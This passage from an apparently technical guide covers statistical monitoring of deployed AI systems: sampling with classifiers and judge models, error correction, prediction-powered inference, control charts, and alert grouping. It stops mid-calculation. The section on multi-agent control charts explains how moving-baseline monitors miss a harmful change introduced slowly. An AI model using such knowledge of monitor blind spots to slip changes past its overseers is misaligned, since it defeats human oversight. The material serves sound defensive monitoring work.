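At Pinterest, a post's weight $w$ is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's weight above zero. The program draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each post, computes the key $-\log(U)/w$, and keeps the $m$ posts with the smallest keys. With equal weights, this is ordinary reservoir sampling. Each post's selection probability is approximately $1 - e^{-w\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest key in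 the sample. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts and raised the score to different powers before using it as a weight. Increasing the power from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. At a power of 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. The sample included a few posts with tiny selection probabilities, and each counted for so many others that they dominated the estimate. A poor score also makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it. In another simulation, where the score became worse at separating violations from other posts, the interval widened by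 up to 63%, while the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

### A cheap classifier followed by a judge

Scoring every conversation with a small classifier is practical, but the number it flags is a poor measure of a rare behaviour, even if the classifier is good. Suppose 1,000 of about 10 million daily conversations show the behaviour. If the classifier flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the others (its false-positive rate), it flags 900 real cases and about 10,000 other conversations each day, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

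If the behaviour becomes twice as common, the number of correct flags rises from 900 to 1,800, but the total rises by only 8%, from about 10,900 to 11,800. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.109% would increase the total by the same amount. The operator can't tell from the number of flags whether the behaviour has doubled or the classifier has become slightly worse.

Two-stage sampling solves this by having a costly judge read a selected subset of the conversations the classifier scored. If the judge can read 100,000 conversations a day, the operator can give it all 10,900 flagged conversations and a random 89,100 of the rest (1 in 112). If we assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes, it finds the 900 real cases among the flagged conversations and about one more in the random sample, which counts as 112 cases in the estimate. The estimated daily total has a standard error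 of about 110 cases, compared with about 320 for a uniform sample of the same size.

The random part also helps the operator detect cases the classifier misses. Suppose users find a new phrasing that produces another 1,000 cases a day, none of which the classifier flags. A judge that read only flagged conversations would detect no change, but the number of cases in the random part would rise from about 1 to about 10.

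Reading only the flagged conversations is the best way to find examples. A reader finds about one real case in every 12 flagged conversations, compared with one in every 10,000 in a uniform sample. But the examples will tend to resemble those the classifier already detects.

| Design | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Estimating any rate, including one that nobody thought of when drawing the sample | Few rare cases |
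| Stratified | Comparing slices, including small ones | Works only for slices chosen in advance |
| Unequal probabilities, or two stages with a random part | Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour that a score can predict | A few heavily weighted cases can dominate |
| Flagged conversations only | Finding examples | Cannot give the overall rate |

### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

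OpenAI encountered the same problem when it estimated how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of mental distress. Its figures from October 2025 are these:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages, so the choice of unit makes a large difference. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users and messages appear in more than one row.

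OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and had outside clinicians review them. It then measured how often the signs occur in real traffic, using a system that flags conversations. It does not publish the sample size, the sampling method or the system's error rates, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty of the figures. For the rarest category, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 messages would produce the estimate of 0.01% even with no real cases.

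OpenAI acknowledges much of this. It says that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly affect the numbers, that its estimates may change materially, and that later measurements may not be comparable with these. It explains in a footnote that detecting a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, as with a medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The company therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty, and the error rates from these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

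### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator knows a classifier's or judge's error rates, it can correct the measured rate. With sensitivity $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and true rate $\theta$, the share of conversations flagged is $p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models. In the invented service, the classifier flags 0.10899% of conversations. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.01%, the true rate.

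The corrected rate is accurate only if $f$ is accurate. If the false-positive rate had risen to 0.109% and the operator still subtracted 0.1%, the behaviour would appear to have doubled. Estimating $f$ with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, still half the true rate, would take about 400,000 human labels on conversations without the behaviour. For very rare behaviours, reducing false positives is therefore better than correcting for them. Pinterest chooses its judge's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction only when false positives make up about a tenth or more of the measured rate. Because errors on rare events mostly push the estimate up, its staff treat a sudden rise as suspect until the model has labelled the same posts again and experts have checked the most influential ones.

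A judge's error rates can also differ from one monitored model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined what happens when researchers measure these rates once and use them for two models. The denominator $r - f$ is a standard measure of a judge's quality, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by this number, so a weak judge magnifies its effect on the comparison. On biology questions from a benchmark, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and a comparison using shared error rates confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. An operator who wants to know whether an update made things worse should therefore measure the judge's error rates again on answers from the new version.

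### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and false-positive rate. A judge labels a large sample of $N$ conversations. People label a small sample of $n$ from the same traffic, and the judge labels these too. With $g$ for the judge's label and $Y$ for the human one, the estimate is

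$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde{X}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

where $\tilde{X}_j$ are the conversations in the large sample and $X_i$ those in the small one. The first term is the judge's rate, and the second is its average error, measured against people. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

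where $\sigma^2_{g-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_g$ that of its labels. When $N$ is large, the width depends almost entirely on how consistent the errors are.

For example, suppose a judge finds factual errors in 6% of 100,000 conversations. People and the judge both check another 2,000, and people find errors in 5% while the judge finds them in 6.5%. The judge's rate is 1.5 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 is 4.5%. If the judge and the people disagree on 2.5% of the 2,000 conversations, the interval around that estimate is ±0.7 points, compared with ±1.0 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 3,700 conversations to get an equally precise estimate.

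Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, this estimator is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same labels.

For rare behaviours, the basic formula for prediction-powered inference can widen the interval, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes poor predictions as merely failing to improve efficiency. The classifier in the invented service is wrong about 10 conversations in 10,000, while the behaviour occurs in 1. Its errors therefore vary more than the human labels do, and the interval is about three times as wide as with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a weight, $\lambda$, that sets how far the estimate relies on the machine labels.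 By the formulas in Chen and colleagues, the best weight here is about 0.08, which makes the interval only 4% narrower than with human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference is thus most useful for fairly common behaviours. For rare ones, the operator gains more by choosing which conversations people read.

The method also treats human labels as correct, but in OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some systems also use a language model to provide the reference labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) does this for Pinterest's product experiments, checking a score that is cheap to produce against labels from a model that experts have validated. Any remaining errors in those labels carry over to the score, so comparing the two can't reveal them.

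### Monitoring with few human labels

An operator who computes a new confidence interval every week and raises an alarm whenever it lies above a limit will eventually get a false alarm, because every check adds a chance of error. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates 50 weeks in which a judge checks 100 conversations a week and people review 20 of them. The true rate of fabricated answers was 28% throughout, below the limit of 30%, but the weekly checks produced four false alarms.

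*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with bounds that hold simultaneously at all times with a chosen probability. The method uses prediction-powered inference to estimate the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on that average exceeds the upper bound on the baseline error rate by more than a set tolerance. The guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts and however poor the machine labels are. The method extends one from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which uses only true labels. Both methods ignore harmless changes.

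Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With better machine labels from GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450.

These gains are small compared with the overall delay. In a second simulation by glide, the rate of fabricated answers began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. A monitor of this type did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55%, even though its settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. If the error rate doubles after 300 normal days, the average since the start takes 34 days to rise by 10%, even with perfect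 labels. Control charts, an older family of alarm rules, can react faster by giving more weight to recent data.

### Deciding when to pay for labels

A monitoring system can vary how often it requests expert labels. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022; first released in 2021) proposed an early policy for deciding when to request them. A detector scores how unusual each new input is, and the policy ranks that score among all earlier ones. The higher the rank, the more often the policy requests a label. It also requests at least one label within each set period, however normal the inputs look, and a budget limits how many it can request.

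The routine labels are needed because a model's accuracy can fall while its inputs stay the same, for example when tax thresholds change but users' questions about them don't. A detector that examines only the questions would miss this. Ginart and colleagues prove that a policy which requests labels only after such a detector flags a change can fail completely, whichever detector it uses. In the worst case, their own policy does about as well as labelling on a fixed schedule. They assume that the data change gradually. Even then, halving the error the operator will tolerate in the accuracy estimate takes about eight times as many labels.

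They compared the three policies on eight data streams, including spam filtering, weather prediction and face recognition. Across three measures of error per stream, MLDemon made the best use of its labels in 19 of 24 comparisons. When labels were scarce, its accuracy estimates had about 20% less error than those of the detector-only policy. The streams had at most 20,000 items each, two of them were synthetic, and none came from a conversational system. MLDemon also assumes that experts answer at once and are always right.

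## Deciding when a number has changed

If a judge model reads 100,000 of the hypothetical service's conversations a day, it will find about 10 cases of the unwanted behaviour. By chance alone, the count will be 6 on some days and 15 on others. A control chart is a rule for deciding which counts to investigate. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, devised the first control charts for factories, and the arithmetic is the same for bad conversations as for defective parts.

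### False alarms and delay

The operator using the simplest chart raises an alarm whenever the count reaches a fixed limit. The table shows how three limits would perform in the invented service.

| Alarm at | Average run length | Delay if the behaviour doubles | Delay if it rises by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 70 days | 1.4 days | 9 days |
| 20 or more | 290 days | 1.9 days | 23 days |
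| 22 or more | 1,430 days | 2.8 days | 71 days |

The average wait for an alarm, in days, is 1 divided by the probability that a day's count reaches the limit of 20. With an average of 10 cases a day, that probability is 0.345%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 290 days. If the behaviour doubles, the average is 20 and the probability is 53%, so the alarm takes 1.9 days on average, counting the day it goes off. After a 30% rise, the average is 13 and the probability is only 4.3%, so the alarm takes about 23 days on average.

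According to the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the usual aim is to minimize the detection delay while keeping the average run length (the expected time until a false alarm) above a chosen value $\gamma$. Because that time is an average, an operator with a limit of 20 still has a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days and a 50% chance in the first 200. Over a long enough period, a false alarm is certain. The method of Zhang and colleagues is slower partly because it limits the chance of ever having a false alarm.

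Detection delay needs a more careful definition because some charts carry information over from one day to the next. If recent counts were low just before the change, such a chart takes longer to react. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed measuring the delay for the worst moment of change and the worst history before it. Moshe Pollak later proposed averaging over the histories and taking only the worst moment. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes Lorden's measure as pessimistic. The two measures agree for a fixed limit, because it is applied to each day's count separately.

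### Shewhart, moving-average and CUSUM charts

A Shewhart chart generalises the fixed limit. If $\mu_0$ is the normal average of a statistic and $\sigma_0$ its normal standard deviation, the operator raises an alarm when the latest value $x_t$ is too far from the average in either direction:

$$|x_t - \mu_0| > 3\sigma_0$$

A Shewhart chart flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance 0.27% of the time, so the average run length, the number of values between false alarms, is 370. The chart is good at catching large, sudden changes but poor at catching small ones, because it uses only the latest value and ten slightly high days in a row count for no more than one.

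An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some memory of the earlier values. It starts at $z_0 = \mu_0$ and takes in each new value with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, today's value has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and so on, and the last three days together make up about half the average. Averaging reduces random variation, so the limits can be closer to $\mu_0$:

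$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma_0\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

The operator chooses $L$ to get the desired average run length. A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to past data, which helps detect small changes, while a large $\lambda$ makes the chart behave more like Shewhart's.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the evidence runs out. E. S. Page published it in 1954. In its standard form, the operator first converts each value into standard deviations from the average, $y_t = (x_t-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$, and then computes

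$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + y_t - k)$$

The alarm goes off when $C_t^+$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum, with the sign of $y_t$ reversed, detects decreases. The allowance $k$ makes the sum tend to fall while the process is normal and to rise after a change. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting $k$ to half the size of the change the operator most wants to catch. The CUSUM then detects a change of that size with the shortest delay of any chart with the same average run length.

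*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, compares the charts on normally distributed data. The first row of its results gives the average run length, and the other rows give the average number of values before the alarm.

| Change in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA, $\lambda=0.2$ | EWMA, $\lambda=0.4$ | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 370 | 465 |
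| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 58 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA with $\lambda=0.2$ detect a change of one standard deviation in less than a quarter of the time the Shewhart chart takes, even though they raise fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for changes of three standard deviations or more, but by less than one observation. The EWMA with $\lambda = 0.4$ has the same average run length between false alarms as the Shewhart chart and is nearly as fast for large changes, so it is a sensible choice for an operator who wants only one chart.

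### The invented service, recomputed with CUSUM

A daily count with an average of 10 has a standard deviation of about 3.2 if it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events. A doubling is then a change of about three standard deviations, and a 30% rise is about one. The fixed limit of 20 is slow to detect the 30% rise, taking 23 days.

For counts, the operator can build a CUSUM from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the day's count fits an average of 13 than an average of 10. The logarithm of this ratio for a count $x_t$ is $x_t \ln 1.3 - 3$, so the rule becomes

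$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + x_t \ln 1.3 - 3)$$

A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$. An operator who will accept at most one false alarm a year on average can therefore set the threshold at $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$.

After a 30% rise, $W_t$ increases on average by $13\ln 1.3 - 3 \approx 0.41$ a day. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the new distribution from the old one using data. In general, CUSUM's worst average delay is roughly the threshold divided by this divergence (*High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, 2025). Here that is $5.9/0.41$, or about 14 days.

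The comparison of 14 days with 23 understates the advantage of CUSUM, because $\ln\gamma$ is a cautious threshold. The guarantee does not account for how far the sum typically overshoots the threshold. With a standard correction for this, the actual average run length is roughly 2,700 days, more than nine times the 290 days for the fixed limit of 20. Lowering the CUSUM threshold to about 3.7 would reduce its average run length to the same 290 days.

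| | Limit of 20 | CUSUM, threshold 5.9 | CUSUM, threshold 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run length | 290 days | 2,700 days | 290 days |
| Delay for a 30% rise | 23 days | 14 days | 9 days |
| Delay for a doubling | 1.9 days | 3.3 days | 2.3 days |

Dividing the rule by $\ln 1.3$ makes it easier to follow. Each day, the operator adds the count to the sum and subtracts 11.43, and the threshold of 3.7 becomes about 14.2. Suppose the counts over seven days are 14, 9, 15, 13, 17, 12 and 16, all below the limit of 20. The sums after each day are 2.6, 0.1, 3.7, 5.3, 10.9, 11.4 and 16.0, so the alarm goes off on the seventh day.

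According to the textbook chapter, practitioners often run a Shewhart and a CUSUM chart together, because each detects a different size of change faster. Two charts produce more false alarms than either alone, so the operator has to widen the limits. A fixed limit of 22 and a CUSUM with threshold 5.9 would together give a false alarm at most about once every 900 days. They would catch a 30% rise in at most 14 days on average and a doubling in less than 3.

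All these figures are for independent counts that follow a Poisson distribution with a normal average of exactly 10, and for a change that is sudden and permanent. CUSUM starts from zero when the change comes, which is its worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he proved CUSUM nearly optimal by his measure when false alarms are very rare, and later authors proved it exactly optimal. CUSUM is optimal in this sense for the change that the operator tuned the chart for. A chart tuned to a 30% rise can also catch a 10% rise, but slowly, because an average of 11 cases is below the 11.43 that the rule subtracts each day.

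The normal average is an estimate. If it comes from ten normal days with about 10 cases each, its standard error is 1. If the true average is 11 and the operator believes it is 10, the limit of 20 gives a false alarm about every 110 days instead of every 290. The textbook chapter describes a correction that widens the limits to allow for this uncertainty. In its example, 100 baseline values gave an estimated standard deviation of 4.5 when the true value was 5. Widening the limits by raising $L$ from 2.94 to 3.38 gave 90% confidence that the average run length was at least the intended 465.

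### Weekly cycles

Suppose traffic falls at weekends and the operator samples 1 conversation in 100, so the normal count is 11 on weekdays and 7.5 at weekends. The average over the week is still 10. With a limit of 20 every day, a false alarm now occurs about once every 150 days, nearly always on a weekday. If the behaviour doubles, the weekend count rises to an average of 15 and has only a 12% chance of reaching the limit on a given day.

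Separate limits of 21 for weekdays and 17 for weekends bring the average run length back to about 250 days and raise that 12% to 34%. For EWMA and CUSUM charts, the operator subtracts the normal value for that day instead of the overall average. Otherwise the charts add up five slightly high weekdays as if they were evidence of a change.

Sampling a fixed number of conversations a day removes the cycle in volume but leaves any cycle in the mix of users. If students use the service mostly on weekdays, and the behaviour is much more common in their conversations, its measured rate will still rise on weekdays.

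Hourly statistics have a daily cycle too. A week contains 168 hours, and four weeks of history provide only four values for each, too few for a reliable average. The operator can estimate one factor for each day of the week and one for each hour of the day, which requires 31 numbers instead of 168. This assumes that the daily pattern has the same shape throughout the week, so the operator should check whether weekends need a separate pattern.

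### Launches

When the operator releases a new model, many statistics change at a known time and for a known reason, which can set off a flood of alarms. Using the old version, running at the same time, as the baseline is better than suspending the alarms for two weeks, because new faults are especially likely just after a release.

If the operator randomly assigns half the users to each version for a week, each half should produce about 35 sampled cases. If the new version doubles the behaviour, its half produces about 70. An even split of the 105 cases would be 52.5 each, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so 70 is more than three standard deviations above that. Weekends, school terms and news events affect both halves alike, so they cancel out.

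Once everyone has the new version, the operator can no longer make this comparison and needs a new baseline for the charts. Xie adds that the guarantees from a score's earlier calibration may also lapse when the system changes, so the operator may have to re-establish them too.

A variant of CUSUM for such restarts starts the sum at half the threshold instead of at zero, so that the chart reacts faster if something is already wrong. In the textbook chapter's example, this head start shortens the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 values to 6.4, while the average run length falls only from 465 to 430. If the process is normal, the sum soon drifts back to zero and the head start has no further effect.

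### Counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Real counts often vary more, because cases cluster or the underlying rate changes from day to day. The effect of this extra variation depends heavily on how large the counts are.

Suppose the true rate of the behaviour varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 10%, perhaps because news stories prompt different questions. A count with mean $\mu$ then has variance $\mu + (0.1\mu)^2$. For the sample, which averages 10 cases a day, the variance is 11 instead of 10, which hardly matters. For all the traffic, which averages 1,000 cases a day, the variance is 11,000 instead of 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 105 instead of the 32 expected under the Poisson model. Three-sigma limits from the Poisson model would be about 905 and 1,095, and the count would fall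 outside them more than one day in three.

Reading every conversation therefore helps less than the Poisson model suggests. If the operator checked the full count once a day, the 1,200 threshold would give a false alarm about once every 35 days, although it seemed very safe under that model.

Sampled counts also produce more false alarms if the underlying rate varies a lot. If the rate varies by 32%, the variance of a count with mean 10 doubles to 20. Statisticians often describe such counts with a negative binomial distribution, which results when the rate follows a gamma distribution. Under this model, the alarm limit of 20 gives a false alarm every 33 days on average. Raising the limit to 26 restores the average time between false alarms to about 330 days, but a doubling of the rate then takes more than four days to detect instead of two.

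The operator can check for this by dividing the variance of the baseline counts by their mean, after removing weekly cycles. If the ratio is well above 1, the limits should use the observed variance. If high days tend to follow high days, the operator also has to allow for the correlation, because EWMA and CUSUM charts will otherwise add up the same disturbance several times. Replaying several months of normal data through the chart and counting the alarms is a simple check on all these assumptions. The methods in *E-detectors* (2022) guarantee an average run length without an exact model of the normal data.

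### Ten thousand charts at once

Operators usually watch many numbers at once. Tracking a hundred statistics in each of a hundred slices requires 10,000 charts. If the charts are all independent and have three-sigma limits, chance produces 10,000 × 0.0027, or about 27 false alarms in every interval. That is about 27 a day for daily charts and 650 a day for hourly ones.

The operator would need limits of about 4.4 standard deviations on each chart to have only a 10% chance of any false alarm on a given day. With those limits, it would take about 13 days to detect a change of three standard deviations, compared with 2 days on a three-sigma chart.

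Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised, counted as zero if there are none. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. For each of $m$ statistics, the operator computes a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a value at least as extreme. After sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, the operator finds the largest $j$ for which

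$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q$$

and raises alarms for the first $j$ statistics. Here $q$ is the false discovery rate the operator will accept.

With 10,000 statistics and $q = 10\%$, a single changed statistic needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less to raise an alarm, which again means about 4.4 standard deviations. If a faulty update clearly changes 50 statistics, the procedure raises about 55 alarms, 5 or 6 of them false, and the limit for each statistic drops to about 3.5 standard deviations. Weaker changes therefore become easier to detect as the number of real changes grows. Three-sigma limits would raise 50 real alarms and 27 false ones on the same day.

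The guarantee has weaknesses for monitoring. On a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and there is a 10% chance of at least one, so an operator who runs the procedure daily still gets false alarms on about one day in 10. The guarantee holds for independent statistics and for some kinds of positive dependence, but only on average. When many statistics share data, false alarms tend to occur together, with none on most days and dozens on a few.

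### Grouping alarms at LinkedIn

When statistics share data, one fault also produces many true alarms. If a search tool breaks, errors, response lengths and refusals may all change, for every language and product setting. The operator wants one report that lists these alarms together.

*AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind at LinkedIn. The system monitors most of the company's production AI models, which turn numerical inputs (called features) into scores. Every day it computes statistics such as the mean of each feature, the share of values that are present, and the mean score. A small neural network predicts the normal range of each statistic from its values over the last 14 or 28 days and the day of the week. A second network estimates the probability that a value outside the range is a real anomaly.

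Xu and colleagues leave the latest three days out of the history because they found that the prediction otherwise adapted to a new fault so quickly that the difference became too small to trigger an alert. They also widen the range for irregular statistics, with irregularity measured by how much week-to-week differences vary.

By default, any anomalous statistic can trigger an alert for the whole model, and the model's owners receive a single email. This makes alerts easier to handle but doesn't reduce the chance of a false alert. A model with 10 features has 21 statistics under the default settings. If they were independent and had three-sigma limits, one of them would fall outside its limits by chance about every 18 days. The company runs more than 1,000 models.

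AlerTiger therefore also filters anomalies. To pass, an anomaly must last at least two days, the value must differ from the prediction by at least 1.3 times the width of the normal range, and the model must handle at least 3% of its product's traffic. Owners can also require several statistics to be anomalous at once, but this filter is off by default.

Xu and colleagues tested AlerTiger on more than 10,000 series, which contained 18 periods that model owners had recognised as real problems. Without filters, it detected all 18, and 47% of its alerts were correct, which implies about 20 false alerts. Prophet, a widely used forecasting program, also detected all 18, and 44% of its alerts were correct. That difference could easily be chance with so few cases, but AlerTiger ran in 35 minutes, while Prophet took 14 hours.

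With all the filters on, half the alerts were correct, and the system missed one of the 18 problems because of the traffic filter. An operator who first gives a new version to 1% of users would have to switch that filter off, because otherwise a fault in the new version would trigger no alert until it reached more users. The recall figures also depend on what owners had noticed, since the test would not count a problem as a miss if neither the owners nor the system detected it.

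In one production case, AlerTiger raised an alert about changes in nine features of a model. The model's owners traced the changes to a user interface redesign that had altered how the company recorded members' activity, and they retrained the model on the new format. An alert like this is useful mainly because it shows the right people all the related changes at once. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Mueller, 2025) lists the joint analysis of many series and the role of people among the practical needs that research has neglected.

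### Fixed and moving baselines

AlerTiger compares each day with the preceding weeks, so its baseline moves. A fixed baseline always comes from the same chosen period. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared moving and fixed baselines in a simulation of AI agents that learn from one another.

The simulation had five agents, each made up of the language model GPT-4o mini and a searchable memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, as the answer to "What is the weather today?" would. Each agent started with the answers to a different part of the list. In every round, each agent chose another at random, asked it five questions and stored the answers. Because the memory search favoured recent entries, agents could replace outdated answers.

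Helm and colleagues monitored the group by asking every agent the questions and embedding the answers. They computed how far apart the agents' answers were, both within a round and between rounds, and reduced these distances to one number per round, which they plotted on Shewhart charts. The fixed chart used the average and standard deviation from rounds 100 to 300, and the moving chart used those from the latest 200 rounds.

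As the agents kept learning, the number drifted below the fixed chart's lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. The moving chart followed the drift and raised few alarms.

In the next experiment, one agent began replacing its answers with a set phrase at round 400, and eventually did so 75% of the time. When this change took 10 rounds, the moving chart gave several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the number stayed largely within the limits because the baseline moved with it. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level. Helm and colleagues then ran 100 simulations of each condition, replacing the language model with a simple rule to save money. With limits of five standard deviations, the moving chart's alarms during the slow change were almost indistinguishable from those with no change.

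If a chart calculates its limits from a moving baseline, that baseline mixes old and new values after a sudden, permanent change. Once the window contains only new values, the chart compares the new state with itself, and the probability of an alarm returns to its normal level. CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same limitation, because it accumulates evidence only while the change is entering the window. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM keeps accumulating evidence of the change, but it also accumulates evidence of every legitimate change.

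The same thing would happen in the invented service. Suppose the unwanted behaviour grows by 0.3% a day, so that it doubles in less than eight months. Each day's expected count is only about 4% above the average of the previous 28 days, however long the growth continues. A moving chart would raise an alarm only slightly more often than usual. A chart with a fixed limit of 20 would typically raise an alarm after about two months, when the behaviour was about 20% more common than at the start.

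Helm and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can avoid this trade-off, so any monitor that raises no alarm while agents learn from a changing environment will miss some harmful change that happens slowly enough. They prove that moving charts have this weakness, but they assume that normal values are independent and all follow the same distribution, which they acknowledge is true of neither real systems nor their own simulation. Their charts also used coordinates computed from all the rounds, including later ones that a live monitor would not have.

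Regardless of those details, no rule that uses only the number can separate good reasons for drift from bad ones, because both can produce exactly the same change. An operator has other information, such as the record of updates and the conversations. It is an open question whether richer data would remove the trade-off, but Helm and colleagues expect that monitors with access to an agent's reasoning or tool calls would still face it.

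Keeping both baselines costs little once the operator has computed the statistics, and the combination of alarms helps to narrow down the cause.

| Fixed baseline | Moving baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A recent, sudden change |
| Alarm | Quiet | Gradual drift, or an older change that the moving baseline has absorbed |
| Quiet | Alarm | A sudden return towards the original level |

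If an alarm on the moving chart turns out to be real, the operator should stop updating that baseline until someone has fixed the fault. Otherwise, after four weeks, a 28-day baseline will contain only data from the period of the fault, and the chart will stop raising alarms while the behaviour is still twice as common as before.

The fixed baseline needs occasional replacement, because after enough legitimate changes it produces constant alarms that everyone ignores. The safest time to replace it is after people have read a sample of recent conversations and judged the new level acceptable. It also makes sense to keep the original baseline and compare against it less often, perhaps once a quarter. If each of ten releases raises the behaviour by 5% and the operator resets the baseline every time, each comparison shows only a 5% rise, but the total rise is 63%.

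A baseline is comparable with new data only if both were measured the same way. When the operator replaces the judge model, the count may change even if the conversations don't. An operator that has stored some conversations from the baseline period, where privacy rules allow it, can recompute the baseline by running the new judge on them.

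## Why text is harder to monitor than counts

A count can only rise or fall, but text can change in topic, tone, layout, accuracy and many other ways, so an operator cannot list every possible change in advance. Most of these changes are harmless. In one week, users may ask more about a football tournament, recipes may begin to list metric units first, and answers about tax may start quoting last year's thresholds. Only the tax answers need fixing, but the other two changes may well be larger.

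### Sensitivity and breadth

Most alarm rules control false alarms by fixing in advance what they measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting difficulty for text as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A narrow measure quickly detects the change it was designed for but may miss all others, while a broad measure responds to more kinds of change but more slowly.

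A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a program turns each conversation into $d = 1{,}000$ independent numbers (coordinates), each with a usual average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An update then raises the average of one coordinate by $\delta = 0.1$.

The average of that coordinate over $n$ conversations has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. An operator who happens to be watching it needs 900 conversations for the shift to equal three standard errors, since $0.1\sqrt{n} = 3$ when $n = 900$.

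An operator who doesn't know where to look can average all the coordinates and test the length of the resulting vector. The squared length, multiplied by $n$, is normally about 1,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d} \approx 45$. The shift adds $n\delta^2 = 0.01n$, so it reaches three standard deviations at

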